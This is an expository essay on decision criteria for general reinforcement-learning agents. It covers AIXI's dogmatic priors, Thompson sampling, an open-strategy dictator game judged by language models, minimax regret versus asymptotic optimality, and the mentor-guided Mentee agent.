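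A different prior can make AIXI indifferent between all policies if it cares only about a fixed number of steps. Suppose it has two buttons and believes that a hidden coin toss before every step decides which button does what. Each toss is independent, so the agent can't learn anything useful from earlier steps, and neither button ever looks better than the other.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a prior natural. AIXI's prior depends on a choice of programming language, because an environment counts as simple if it has a short program in that language. Requiring that the language can run programs from an ordinary language with only a short translator would not exclude every bad language. In the example where the punishing environment has a probability of about 99%, the translator needs at most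 7 bits. We would also have to decide which language is ordinary.

Dogmatic priors have less effect on some agents. The threat of endless punishment doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. Leike and Hutter also mention that an agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally, whatever its prior, in environments where it observes the full state and can always get back to any state it has left.

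### Making the agent explore

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward would justify. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, it picks something other than the punishing environment about 1% of the time. So it will eventually disobey, and if it isn't punished, it can rule out the punishing environment for good.

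Leike proves that the value of an agent using Thompson sampling approaches that of the best policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this kind of exploration against dogmatic priors. But if the punishing environment is the real one, an agent that explores this way will disobey and get 0 forever.

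### Nine strategies and a judge

Admissibility depends on the list of states, and buddy environments are an extreme case of this. Michael Glass gives a small example in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. One player, the dictator, can read a recipient's written strategy before deciding whether to split 60 units equally with the recipient or take them all. Glass used nine strategies, most of them a few sentences long. For each pair, including each strategy paired with itself, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and judged which choice the dictator's strategy implied.

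Each strategy plays once as dictator and once as recipient against each opponent. Receiving v units is worth ln(1 + v), so extra units are worth less to a player who already has many. Here are the combined payoffs for four of the strategies, with the opponents along the top:

| | Mirror | Always share | Always take | Chivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation coalition | 6.9 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
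| Mirror | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Always share | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Always take | 4.1 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Mirror shares if the recipient would share with it. The cooperation coalition shares with cooperative strategies, but takes from those that would share even with a taker. Chivalry, which appears only as an opponent in this table, treats the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares.

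Always sharing does as well as Mirror except against a strategy that takes, so Mirror weakly dominates it. The coalition weakly dominates always taking, because it takes from the overly generous just as reliably and also gets Mirror to share. Both relations hold against all nine strategies. Of the nine, only Mirror, the coalition and Chivalry are not weakly dominated.

Chivalry has a large effect on this result because it punishes the coalition for taking from generous players. The coalition scores 4.1 against it, and Mirror scores 6.9. If we remove Chivalry from the tournament, the coalition becomes weakly dominant, because it does at least as well as every other strategy against each of the remaining eight. Mirror then becomes inadmissible, even though it had the highest total score among the nine and neither document has changed.

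Adding strategies can have the opposite effect. Glass points out that no strategy is weakly dominant against every strategy someone could write, because for any given strategy there could be another that detects and punishes it. Similarly, adding a document that rewards the policy of always taking could make that policy admissible.

This is one study, and its single author chose the strategies and payoffs. When he had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same pairs, they agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively. Their agreement doesn't settle every question of interpretation. For instance, when Mirror meets a copy of itself, the text is consistent with both copies sharing or both taking. The original judge favored sharing because it seemed in the spirit of the strategy.

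### Minimax regret and long-run optimality

A designer who wants to exclude more policies can use a stronger criterion, such as minimax regret. A policy's regret in an environment is how much less it earns there than the best policy for that environment, and minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the coin example, always guessing 0.3 has a regret of 0.49 if the coin always lands heads. The minimax regret estimate is (number of heads + 5)/110, which has an expected regret of about 0.002 whatever the coin's bias.

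Another option is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment on the list, the agent eventually does as well as any policy could from the position it has reached by then.

The two criteria can disagree. Suppose a machine has a red button that pays 6 per step. Its blue button either pays 10 per step or breaks the machine permanently, after which nothing pays. These are the long-run payoffs per step:

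| | Blue pays 10 | Blue breaks the machine | Largest regret | Optimal in the long run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press red | 6 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Try blue, and keep pressing it if it works | 10 | 0 | 6 | Yes |

Neither policy dominates the other. Minimax regret favors red, because the agent can miss out on at most 4 with red. Long-run optimality requires trying blue, because otherwise the agent might forever earn 4 less than it could. If blue breaks the machine, the agent still counts as optimal in the long run, since nobody could earn anything from a broken machine.

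Minimax regret ignores how likely each environment is. If there is only a 1% chance that blue breaks the machine, trying blue yields an expected 9.9 per step, so the agent gives up 3.9 per step by pressing red. The criterion also isn't always cautious. If the agent may choose at random, it can reduce its largest regret to 2.4 by trying blue with a probability of 40%, but it then has a 40% chance of breaking the machine if the machine is fragile.

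The choice can also depend on an option that the agent doesn't take. Suppose we add a green button that yields 15 per step where blue yields 10, but yields −10 per step forever where blue breaks the machine. If the agent has to pick one policy without randomizing, the largest regrets are now 9 for red, 6 for trying blue and 16 for green. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret therefore switches from red to trying blue because green was added, even though it doesn't choose green. Adding a third policy doesn't affect whether one of two given policies weakly dominates the other, since their payoffs stay the same.

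Minimax regret also excludes little when the list of environments is long enough. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's first action is "left" and 0 forever otherwise, and another gives the reverse rewards. Every policy that doesn't randomize has a regret of 1 in one of them. If rewards are between 0 and 1, that is the largest regret possible, so minimax regret over all computable environments ranks all non-randomizing policies equally.

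Minimax regret can even permit weakly dominated policies. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies a training method in which an adversary chooses the levels where a learning agent has the most regret. Some levels are T-shaped mazes with a goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end, and gets 1 for guessing right and −1 for guessing wrong. Guessing at random is the best it can do over both versions, and leaves a regret of 1. Other levels are ordinary mazes, where the agent gets 0.9 for reaching the goal and its regret is at most 0.9.

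An agent that guesses at random in the T-shaped mazes satisfies minimax regret even if it never solves an ordinary maze. An agent that guesses the same way but also solves the ordinary mazes weakly dominates it, yet both satisfy minimax regret. In training, the adversary keeps choosing T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, so the agent may rarely see ordinary ones.

Minimax regret satisfies a weaker dominance condition. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) relates minimax regret to total domination, in which one policy's worst result in any environment is better than another's best. Minimax regret never selects a totally dominated policy. But the agent that solves the ordinary mazes does badly when it guesses wrong in a T-shaped maze, so it doesn't totally dominate the agent that solves none of the ordinary ones.

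Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement in which the agent first minimizes its largest regret. It then keeps its behavior fixed in the levels where that regret occurs and minimizes the largest regret in the remaining levels, repeating this until it has covered every level. In the example, the agent would keep guessing at random in the T-shaped mazes and learn to solve the others. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that going through every level this way isn't feasible in practice.

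Long-run optimality can have much worse consequences. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are sure to become optimal in every computable environment. The paper proves that if the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with any real power in the world could normally find a way to destroy itself.

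The agent can't stop exploring, because an action that has always failed might start to succeed later. Suppose it keeps getting opportunities to do something that has a 1% chance of destroying it. It has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and if the opportunities never end, it will almost certainly be destroyed. Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that an agent designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where the assumption is false.

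The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions, and the probability that it hands over control eventually falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing agents designed for long-run optimality.

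Mentee's guarantee depends on how well its mentor acts. If the mentor knows that the blue button breaks the machine, Mentee can learn to press red without ever testing blue. But if the mentor always presses red out of caution, Mentee can also press red forever and still meet its guarantee, even if blue would have given a reward of 10.
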